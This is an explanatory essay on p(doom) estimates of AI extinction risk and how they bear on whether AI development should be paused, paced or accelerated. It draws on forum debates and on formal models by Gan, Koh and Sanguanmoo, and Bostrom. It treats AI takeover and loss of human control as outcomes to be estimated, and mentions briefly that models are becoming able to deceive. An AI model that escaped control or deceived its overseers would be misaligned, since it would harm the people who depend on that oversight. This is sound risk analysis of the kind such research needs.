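# Low estimates of AI existential risk and support for rapid AI development

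## What p(doom) measures and what people mean by acceleration

A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A risk of either outcome is called an existential risk. People who build or study AI often give their p(doom) as a single percentage. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. It remained insider jargon until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public.

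The debate over AI extinction reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, wrote a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

People who give a very low p(doom) often want companies to develop AI quickly, and people who give a high one often want them to slow down. These opinions occur together so often that "doomer" and "accelerationist" have each come to describe both a person's estimate of the risk and the pace they prefer. But a p(doom) is a belief about what will happen, and people need some values and further beliefs to get from it to a view about how fast AI should be developed.

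### Why two figures may not be comparable

A person's p(doom) depends on what they count as doom. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, and others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), gave about 20% for an AI takeover and about 50% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either number could be called his p(doom), but the headlines used the 50%.

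A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on how they define doom. Lumpenspace, a user sympathetic to accelerationism, gave two estimates in the comments under Katja Grace's LessWrong essay *Winning the power to lose* (2025). If doom means a universe with no intelligence in it, lumpenspace's estimate is very low, and lower with advanced AI than without it. The estimate is quite high if doom means that humans stop being the most intelligent species, an outcome lumpenspace calls immaterial.

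Time horizons cause as much trouble, because people often leave them out. The campaign group PauseAI warns readers of its list of estimates about this. When people do state a horizon, it can change the comparison considerably. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts human extinction at more than 10% within the next decade. Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong commenter who places himself on the accelerationist side, puts extinction caused directly by AI at roughly 4% within thirty years. If Hubinger's rate held steady for three decades, his total would be at least 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That is about seven times Barnett's estimate, while the raw figures differ by a factor of two and a half. A steady rate is a crude assumption, since many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best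 humans at nearly all intellectual work. Barnett also gives a substantially higher p(doom) over the next 10,000 years, because humanity could vanish for many reasons in that time.

Then there is the matter of what the estimate takes for granted. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, a person's overall figure is roughly a product:

P(doom) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(doom, given that someone builds it)

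Many quoted figures are only the second factor. Another commenter under Grace's essay, Random Developer, estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years, a 90% chance that superintelligence follows within five more, and a chance of at least 90% that humans then lose control within another five. Taking the last step as 90%, the product is 40.5%. With the same beliefs, Random Developer could therefore answer 90% assuming superintelligence, 81% assuming only human-level AI, and 40.5% assuming neither. All three figures cover only loss of control, and Random Developer could not say how likely an uncontrolled superintelligence would be to treat people well.

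Geoffrey Irving is a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" from the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Later that month, Irving said this estimate assumed that someone creates superintelligence, so the unconditional figure must be lower unless Irving is certain that will happen.

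A person's p(doom) also depends on the policies they expect. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, has a p(doom) of 40%, and explains that the other 60% is largely the chance that the world manages to pause. Someone who thought AI equally dangerous but a pause less likely would report a higher figure. In September 2026, the pseudonymous developer of the voice-synthesis site 15.ai put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at under 1%, because humanity would always find ways to intervene. That belief is coherent, but an estimate that is low because people are expected to intervene is a poor argument against intervening.

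Finally, some people report their own hunch, while others first adjust it to account for other people's views. Hinton gave both kinds of estimate in June 2024, saying that his personal impression was above 50% but that he put the figure at 10–20% after considering what others think. Hinton has also told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", a remark that Axios quoted alongside the estimates.

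Even with those cautions, estimates range from near zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who had given 99%, with Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, who puts the probability at effectively zero. Neither has moved toward the other since. LeCun gave a figure below 0.01% in April 2024, and in October 2026 he said the prospect of AI wiping out humanity did not worry him "at all", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

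| Person | Estimate | Date | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | near zero | October 2026 | AI wiping out humanity | Forlini |
| Matthew Barnett | about 4% | May 2025 | extinction directly from AI, within 30 years | comments under Grace |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | September 2026 | extinction, within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | June 2024 | extinction | Axios |
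| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | October 2026 | everyone dying from smarter-than-human AI | Irving |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | reported September 2026 | existential catastrophe | Axios |

A shared definition of p(doom) would not reconcile LeCun's estimate with Yampolskiy's, but it might considerably narrow the differences in the middle of the table. Hubinger and Amodei could expect the same future and still give different figures if only one of them counts the many bad outcomes that stop short of killing everyone.

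### Four preferences about pace

"Fast" and "slow" are no tidier than "doom". At least four positions hide behind them.

Speeding AI up means acting to bring powerful systems sooner, for instance by subsidizing data centers or removing rules that delay construction. Leaving AI alone means the government has no policy on pace, and companies move as fast as funding and competition allow. People generally use "accelerationism" for both the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible and the weaker view that nobody should ever deliberately slow them. A libertarian who objects to AI subsidies as strongly as to AI regulation is an accelerationist only in the weaker sense. Speeding AI up and leaving it alone are easy to confuse at the moment because competition already keeps the industry close to full speed.

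Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not halting, gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, described a similar approach in the discussion under Grace's essay. Greenblatt would wait until AI systems could automate all the work relevant to safety, and would then slow or stop only the growth of general underlying capability. Companies could keep applying existing AI, and some kinds of development could continue. Greenblatt used "pause", "halt" and "slowdown" more or less interchangeably for this, which suggests that even specialists use these terms loosely.

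Strictly, a pause is a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI. The best-known proposal is the open letter of March 2023, signed by Bengio and Elon Musk among others. It called for a six-month moratorium on further scaling, "by government fiat if necessary", as Aaronson puts it in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, replied in *TIME* that six months was far too short and that scaling should stop entirely. Both positions count as support for a pause, though the letter's version might do little more to a company than delay a product launch.

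Questionnaires do not always reflect these distinctions. Field asked 111 AI experts when "we should build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. The question is about timing, so someone who chose "soon, but not as fast as possible" might want regulators to pace the industry, or might want them to stay out and simply dislike the idea of a rush.

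The most visible accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began on Twitter in 2022. One of its founders, Beff Jezos, whom *Forbes* later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, recalled in a recorded conversation that the group bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good it can, and many of its members worry about AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains that the name e/acc is a jab at that movement. Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They argue that thermodynamics favors arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive examples, and that people should help the process along. They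 also hold that competitive markets adapt better than any central controller can, and they say they have no particular allegiance to biological life.

This doctrine blurs the difference between accelerating the process and letting the market find its own way, and its founders want both. The doctrine hardly needs a low p(doom), because if what matters is that intelligence spreads, in whatever material, then machines replacing humans need not count as a loss. The argument is weak where it moves from what the universe supposedly favors to what anyone ought to want. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* offers little support for that step beyond an appeal to the "will of the universe".

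### Do accelerationists simply see less risk?

Grace's essay is about most supporters of fast AI, who are not trying to follow the will of the universe. Grace argues that an accelerationist who wins control over the pace of AI has won in the way that a dog wins by escaping onto the road. The dog enjoys its escape, but whether it benefits depends on whether the road is safe. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive and have a good future, so the two camps share the same goals and disagree about whether fast AI development is safe. Whichever camp is wrong about that will be worse off if it gets its way.

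Adam Kaufman replied that not all accelerationists think the risk is close to zero. People may understand the gamble equally well and still choose differently because they value the outcomes differently. Some would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of superintelligence that serves human ends, while others would refuse even a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. Evidence about AI would not settle this difference in values. If death has a value of 0 and the continuation of ordinary life a value of 1, then by expected value, anyone who takes the first gamble must value utopia at 2 or more, while anyone who refuses the second must value it at less than about 1.11.

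Knight Lee answered that accelerationism and a low p(doom) still go together strongly. Lee wrote that people used to have a good selfish reason to hurry, which was to see the technology arrive before they died of old age, but that this reason is much weaker now that they expect it so soon. Lee conceded that some people see the danger and race ahead anyway, because they think things will go better if their own country builds superintelligence than if an adversary does. But Lee maintained that even this is mostly a factual disagreement about how bad the world would be if the adversary got there first.

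Kaufman and Lee can both be right, since Kaufman claims that a certain kind of accelerationist exists and Lee claims that the kind is uncommon. Lee offered no data, though Field found that experts who thought catastrophic risks were overstated tended to want AGI sooner. But Lee's concession weakens Lee's case more than it seems to, because how a rival's superintelligence would behave is a factual question that p(doom) does not measure. Two people with the same values and a p(doom) of 20% could still disagree about whether to race or stop because they had different expectations of China. Barnett, an accelerationist, agreed with Kaufman, writing that such disagreements often come down to values and not just facts.

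People hold all four combinations of a low or high estimate and support for fast or slow AI development. Here, low means close to zero and high means roughly 10% or more, so Barnett's 4% falls in between. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a p(doom) of zero in 2024 and has signaled support for a fast pace by putting "e/acc" in a social media profile. Yudkowsky puts his estimate at over 95% and favors a complete shutdown.

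The usual labels leave out the other two pairings, a low estimate with a slow pace and a high estimate with a fast one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, is an example of the first. Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but not the later statement on extinction risk, and told reporters that the risks were "maybe not literally existential" (Taipei Times, 2023). In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) urged the public to stop using the technology while professing not to worry much about extinction. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus complained that nobody had explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Amodei is an example of the second pairing, seeing a one-in-four chance of things going very badly while running one of the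 leading AI companies. Running such a company is only indirect evidence, though, of the pace Amodei would choose for everyone.

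## When delay is worth its cost

Logan Riggs, another commenter under Grace's essay, offered a simple way to get from a p(doom) to a preferred pace of AI development. About 1% of the world's people die each year. If successful AI would prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean losing roughly 1% of humanity. So a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers p(doom) by at least one percentage point.

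Riggs's test is one case of a more general rule. Delay pays when:

risk reduction from delay × loss in a catastrophe > cost of waiting

The risk reduction from delay is the number of percentage points by which p(doom) falls if powerful AI arrives a given amount of time later. Riggs counts everyone alive as the loss in a catastrophe, and the people who die in the meantime as the loss from waiting. Suppose N people are alive, a share m of them die each year, and a delay of T years lowers p(doom) by Δ. Delay is then worthwhile when Δ × N > m × T × N. N cancels, leaving Δ > m × T.

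The true death rate is somewhat lower than Riggs's round figure. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. To be worthwhile, a year's delay therefore has to lower p(doom) by at least 0.75 percentage points. This threshold is slightly too high, because people who die during the delay are worse off for it only if AI would not have killed them anyway. Correcting for this lowers the threshold to about 0.6 points at a p(doom) of 20%, and makes little difference at very low estimates.

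### Whose lives the rule counts

Michael Dickens objected that the one-point bar is right only for someone who doesn't care at all about people not yet born. Riggs agreed, and added that valuing the unborn would lower the bar drastically, since extinction would also prevent every later generation. The bar also depends on which living people someone cares about. Few young children die in any given year, so Riggs thought a parent who cared mostly about their own children should accept a year's delay for 0.1 points, or possibly 0.02.

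The test also assumes that successful AI would prevent most ordinary deaths. Barnett, who opposes slowing down, assumes the same when he asks how bad it would be to delay medical technologies that would have saved "our aging parents" and billions of others. If AI prevented only half of those deaths, the bar would halve, to under 0.4 points a year.

Other commenters proposed different bars. Greenblatt guessed that common-sense values imply a bar of about 0.1 points for a year of delay, because people care more about their children and about humanity having a future than about ending death from old age. Barnett thought the common-sense bar was closer to a full point, and pointed out that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that people also spend very little on preventing death from aging, so their spending is poor evidence that they'd gamble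 to end it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that societies would endorse a bar of only about 0.01 points.

Greenblatt's own threshold for delay is 0.002 points if the only harm from waiting is that people die. It rises to 0.1 once he includes the chance that a nuclear war, pandemic or other shock leads to powerful AI being built under worse government. Riggs's test omits this risk, which counts against delay even for someone who isn't much troubled by deaths from old age.

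### The level of risk and the change in risk

For someone whose p(doom) is 0.5%, a delay can gain at most 0.5 points, by removing all of that risk. If each year of delay loses 0.75 points, they should be willing to wait at most eight months. A real delay would remove only part of the risk, so they should accept less. People who argue from a low p(doom) to a fast pace are right that nobody can gain more from a delay than the risk they started with.

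This cap is looser when the bar is lower. With a bar of 0.1 points a year, the same person could accept a delay of up to five years. With Greenblatt's 0.002, the cap would be 250 years, which is no practical limit. A p(doom) of 0.5% is therefore a strong argument against a long pause only for someone who gives little weight to future generations.

A high estimate of the risk leaves more room for delay to help, but doesn't by itself favor delay. If p(doom) is 20%, a year's delay that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by two percentage points and is easily worth it, while one that removes a fiftieth lowers it by only 0.4 points and isn't. Two people who agree that p(doom) is 20% should therefore differ on whether to delay if they disagree this much about how far a year would reduce the risk.

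Very high estimates of risk are an exception, because delay can then be worthwhile even if it leaves the risk unchanged. Riggs's test counts lives, but postponing a catastrophe also gives people more time to live. Random Developer supports delay for this reason, comparing humanity to a patient with incurable cancer who can only hope for more good years. Suppose p(doom) is 90% and a year's delay does nothing to reduce it. Each living person gains 0.9 years on average, while the 0.75% of people who die during that year lose a one-in-ten chance of being saved by AI. Their loss would outweigh the gain only if being saved was worth about 1,200 extra years of life. At a p(doom) of 20%, the threshold is 33 years, and many people who expect AI to cure aging would hope for more than that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts years of life in his 2026 work on when to build superintelligence.

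Barnett and Greenblatt disagree mostly about how much a pause would reduce the risk. Barnett estimates the risk at 4%, so a one-year pause would have to remove nearly a fifth of it to be worthwhile, and he is very skeptical that it would remove a meaningful amount. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, or maybe a third. A two-year pause would have to remove 1.5 percentage points of Barnett's 4% to be worthwhile. Halving the 4% would remove two points, which is just enough, but cutting it by a third would fall just short. The comparison is rough because takeover and extinction aren't the same outcome, but it suggests that Barnett could keep his low estimate and still come to support a pause.

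### What determines how much a delay achieves

Extra time lowers the risk mainly if researchers have something useful to do with it, so the value of a delay depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

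People also learn about AI by using it. Barnett thinks safety research depends on a feedback loop between development and real-world applications, and that a pause would break it. This is a good objection to freezing everything, but a much weaker one to Greenblatt's proposal, which would let companies keep deploying the systems they already have.

Rivals limit how long one country can wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. By its estimate, the US could delay for about a year on its own, whereas an international agreement could allow a delay of years or even decades.

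Amodei and Eli Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, both think that delay lowers the risk from AI, but they disagree about how much of it a year or two would remove. If Amodei is right, a year is plenty, while Lifland's view implies that it is far too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He wants to slow down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating that agreement.

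### Why slowing down can raise the risk

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a delay would lower the risk and when it would backfire. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its growing computing power among customers, research on capability and research on safety. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At any moment, the chance of catastrophe per month is:

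(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation, so it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves both hazards for every later model.

Slowing down is harmful if it adds no safety knowledge, because the company takes the same steps but spends more months operating dangerous models. Gan expresses the value of a month's pause as m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained that month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of pausing for the month.

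Gan takes figures from an AI Futures Project example in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% risk of catastrophe, which careful regulation could reduce to about 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. These figures imply that a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause is worth about 0.117, or 2.9 points off the probability of catastrophe. Ordinary deaths in a month come to about 0.06% of the population, so the reduction in risk is almost fifty times what Riggs's test requires.

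If Gan's figures are scaled down to a p(doom) of 0.5%, the first month of a pause removes only 0.04 points of risk, less than the 0.06 needed to justify the delay. But if the company moved its capability computing into safety research during the pause, it would learn roughly twice as fast, and the month would remove 0.09 points. So a short, productive pause could be worthwhile even at 0.5%, but not one longer than eight months.

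Gan compares several rules that a government might impose. Every rule in this table except the last delays AI by up to a year. The changes in risk are in percentage points, starting from 75% at full speed.

| Rule | Safety research works as assumed | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cap capability research at 7.7% of computing power and give 25% to safety | −58.6 | +5.4 |
| Pause for a year and move the freed computing power to safety | −54.8 | −4.9 |
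| Pause for a year and give all computing power to customers | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Let researchers use only AI models that are 21 months old | −6.8 | +16.8 |
| Move computing power from customers to safety, with no delay | −29.1 | 0 |

The cap on capability research does the most good if safety research works, but does harm if it doesn't. The two pauses lower the risk slightly even when safety research is useless, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. The company afterward moves through the most dangerous levels faster and is exposed to each for less time. This result depends on Gan's assumption that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. The AI Futures Project worries about that danger, because computing power left idle under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement collapsed. Even in Gan's model, a year-long pause raises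 the risk if safety research is useless and the pause starts later than about month 13, because by then the company is operating a dangerous model while it waits.

Gan also disagrees about timing with the AI Futures Project, whose numbers he uses. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when AI systems are capable enough to help with safety work. In Gan's main scenario, a month of delay is worth most at the very beginning, because what researchers learn then protects every later model. Tripling the productivity of safety research over the period doesn't change this. A later pause does noticeably better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for stronger models, in which case the best starting date is around month 9. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Gan's scenario begins when AI has already automated software engineering.

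The paper's main result is that a regulator may be unable to limit both the danger from AI and the delay. Suppose a government wants to cap the monthly danger at about 1.6% per company and delay AI by no more than a year. With no safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Learning enough to make up the difference would take 17.2 of the 30 available months, even if all computing power went to safety research. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both limits.

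Under one policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development schedule, which by then takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half. This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level, and it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had.

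Gan says these magnitudes are judgments, not estimates, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The starting risk of 75% matters less for what a regulator can promise. When Gan reran the scenario with starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and scaled the cap on danger to match, the productivity needed to keep both promises stayed the same.

### Speed limits when nobody knows the risk

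The regulator in Gan's model knows how dangerous AI is but not how well safety research works. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous at all. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a company decides in each period how far to scale it up and can't reverse what it has done. Everyone learns more about the technology whether the company scales up or waits, but scaling up risks expanding something harmful, and waiting postpones the benefits.

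In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company may know more than its regulator, and it cares too little about harm to others or stands to gain too much from success. The regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how skewed its incentives are. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guarantee against the worst case. The limit caps how far the technology may grow in each period and changes as new information arrives, and the company pays no penalty for staying under it.

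The regulator caps development at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. If a company that is more willing to take risks than society still goes slower than the cap, it probably has bad news or wants to keep its options open in case it gets some, and society benefits from its caution. A second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible levels. For these, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway through.

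This kind of speed limit needn't slow anything down, since a regulator who was certain that the technology was good would set the cap at the maximum from the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because further scaling did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from it. They also think the world may still be some distance from needing any policy action. Their model can include safety work by letting a bad technology become good over time, though more slowly the further it has already scaled. Waiting then helps people both learn about the danger and reduce it. The theorems show what form a limit should take but not where to set it, so they don't resolve the disagreement between Barnett and Greenblatt.

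### Not slowing down versus speeding up

Nobody should impose a delay that fails Riggs's test, but that failure alone doesn't justify speeding AI up. Getting AI a year sooner saves about 0.75% of the world's people, and speeding it up is justified only if that benefit exceeds the rise in p(doom) from hurrying plus the cost of any subsidies.

Accelerating AI development by a year may well raise p(doom) more than delaying it by a year would lower it. Suppose that, at a p(doom) of 20%, a year's delay would remove 0.4 points, while a year's acceleration would add a full point because companies would skip tests that they now have time to run. Neither change would then be worthwhile, and the current pace would be the best of the three. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.5% can accept a larger increase, since a year's acceleration is worthwhile as long as it leaves p(doom) below about 1.25%. But they still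 need some view of how acceleration would affect the risk. Riggs mentioned that it might increase tensions between nuclear-armed states, though he could see arguments either way.

Governments can also reduce the risk without slowing AI development. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some policies make AI safer without meaningfully affecting innovation. They recommend that governments avoid overregulating now and build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The last rule in Gan's table is a policy of this kind. In his main scenario, it lowers the risk by 29 points without changing any development date, but it leaves customers with less computing power.

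## Acceptable risk when only people alive today count

Riggs's test compares numbers of deaths, while Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares years of life. Counting years makes the case for hurrying much stronger, because someone whom AI saves from old age could gain centuries. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. If AI kills everyone, this view counts the years that living people lose but not the later generations who never exist. The paper is surprising coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work, such as "Astronomical Waste", helped convince many people that the far future matters enormously.

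Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, a comparison sometimes made by people who fear it. The patient may die during the operation but will die fairly soon without it, so it makes sense to ask how risky the surgery is, how much life it could add, and whether a better surgeon will be available next year.

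### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch goes badly, he assumes that everyone dies at once.

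Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97%. That is the model's risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still favors going ahead. The general formula is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. At a constant death rate m, people live another 1/m years on average, so 40 more years makes m₀ 1/40, and 1,400 more years makes m₁ 1/1,400. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cutoff rises to 98.6%.

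The cutoff is much lower if AI does less for health. If superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the cutoff falls to 33%. The cutoff also depends on who gets the treatment, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If 1% of people got 1,400 years and everyone else still got 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the cutoff would be about 25%.

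### Choosing a launch date

A 97% cutoff makes sense only if waiting wouldn't make the launch any safer. Bostrom's second model drops that assumption. The risk starts at p₀, and safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. Writing r for −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is p₀ × e^(−rt), and the delay that gives living people the most expected years is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

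If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

The formula follows the same rule as Riggs's test, but with years of life in place of deaths. The new cutoff is (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), the level of risk at which the gain and the loss from waiting balance. Without any safety progress, r is zero and the cutoff is 97% again. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, the cutoff is 18.6%. To reach that level, someone should wait about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

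| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | launch now | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | launch now | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
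| 99% | 1.7 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

These are Bostrom's figures with one correction. The paper gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a commenter who recalculated the table got 31.4, and the formula gives the same result.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. When it is very fast, the risk soon becomes too low to justify further delay. Delays are longest when progress is moderate, because each year removes enough risk to be worth the wait but the work takes many years.

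On this view, a low p(doom) favors speed. At 1%, the best choice is to launch at once unless safety research is extraordinarily fast, and even then the best wait is under two months. But many high estimates favor speed too. If safety research removes only 1% of the risk each year, launching immediately is best whether the risk is 1%, 20% or 50%. Someone who shares Bostrom's assumptions could therefore be an accelerationist without thinking that AI is safe.

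The result for high estimates, though, depends heavily on the model's assumption of a constant death rate. If people have 40 years left on average and the rate never changes, 2.5% of them die each year. But the relevant rate for a delay of a few years is the actual one, about 0.75%, which is lower because most people die when they're old. At that rate, the cutoff at 10% yearly progress falls from 18.6% to about 6%. Someone who starts at 20% should then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months, even after accounting for the rise in the death rate as today's population ages. Someone who starts at 1% should still launch at once. At 1% yearly progress, the cutoff falls from 69% to about 39%, so a person at 20% should still launch immediately but a person at 50% should not.

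The 18.6% cutoff depends little on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom told commenters that he had picked that figure somewhat arbitrarily, and several thought that a successful superintelligence would let people live far longer. But replacing it with a million years raises the cutoff only to 19.2%, because once the possible gain in lifespan is very large, the result depends almost entirely on the chance of living to receive it.

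### How much distant years are worth

The calculations so far count a year of life in the year 3000 as much as a year of life now. Bostrom also tries a 3% discount rate, at which a year of life a decade from now counts for about three-quarters as much as one today, and a year a century from now for about a twentieth. At this rate, living 1,400 more years is worth less than twice as much as living 40 more, and the now-or-never cutoff falls from 97% to about 44%.

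He then makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life today, which has the opposite effect. Finally, he assumes that extra life is worth less the more of it people get. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Drawing on studies in health economics, Bostrom raises the total amount of discounted, quality-adjusted life to the power 0.74, so that twice as much life is worth only about 1.67 times as much.

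The table shows the effect of these changes as each is added to the ones above it. The cutoffs follow from his formulas, and the waits assume that safety research removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumption | Cutoff if waiting brings no safety | Wait at 20% | Wait at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
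| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra life loses value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

At a starting risk of 1%, the advice in all four rows is to launch now. At 50%, two people who agree on p(doom) could get opposite advice. Someone who discounts the future by 3% and expects no improvement in safety should never launch, while someone who also expects life to become twice as good should launch immediately.

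The best date also depends on a person's age and health. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, the undiscounted formula implies that someone with five years left to live should launch at any risk below about 65%, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to about 11%. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, would bring the best launch date forward. This conclusion could reverse for someone who thinks that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. Old people would then have little to gain from a launch, and young people would have a lot to lose. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it stems mainly from the illness and loneliness that now come with old age.

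### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models above assume that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research progresses at a steady rate. In the next model, Bostrom separates the period before anyone has built AGI from the period between building it and deploying it widely. During the first period, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so he expects a burst of progress that later slows.

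In one scenario, AGI is ten years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk per year until then. After AGI arrives, research removes 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. Suppose someone can choose both when AGI arrives and how long to pause before deploying it. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which covers the two fastest periods of safety research. Deployment comes 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Even at a starting risk of 80%, it comes 2.8 years before that date.

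Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The position combines acceleration with a pause, so it fits neither camp. It goes further than the usual argument against delay, because in this scenario even someone who estimates the risk at 50% should want AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive.

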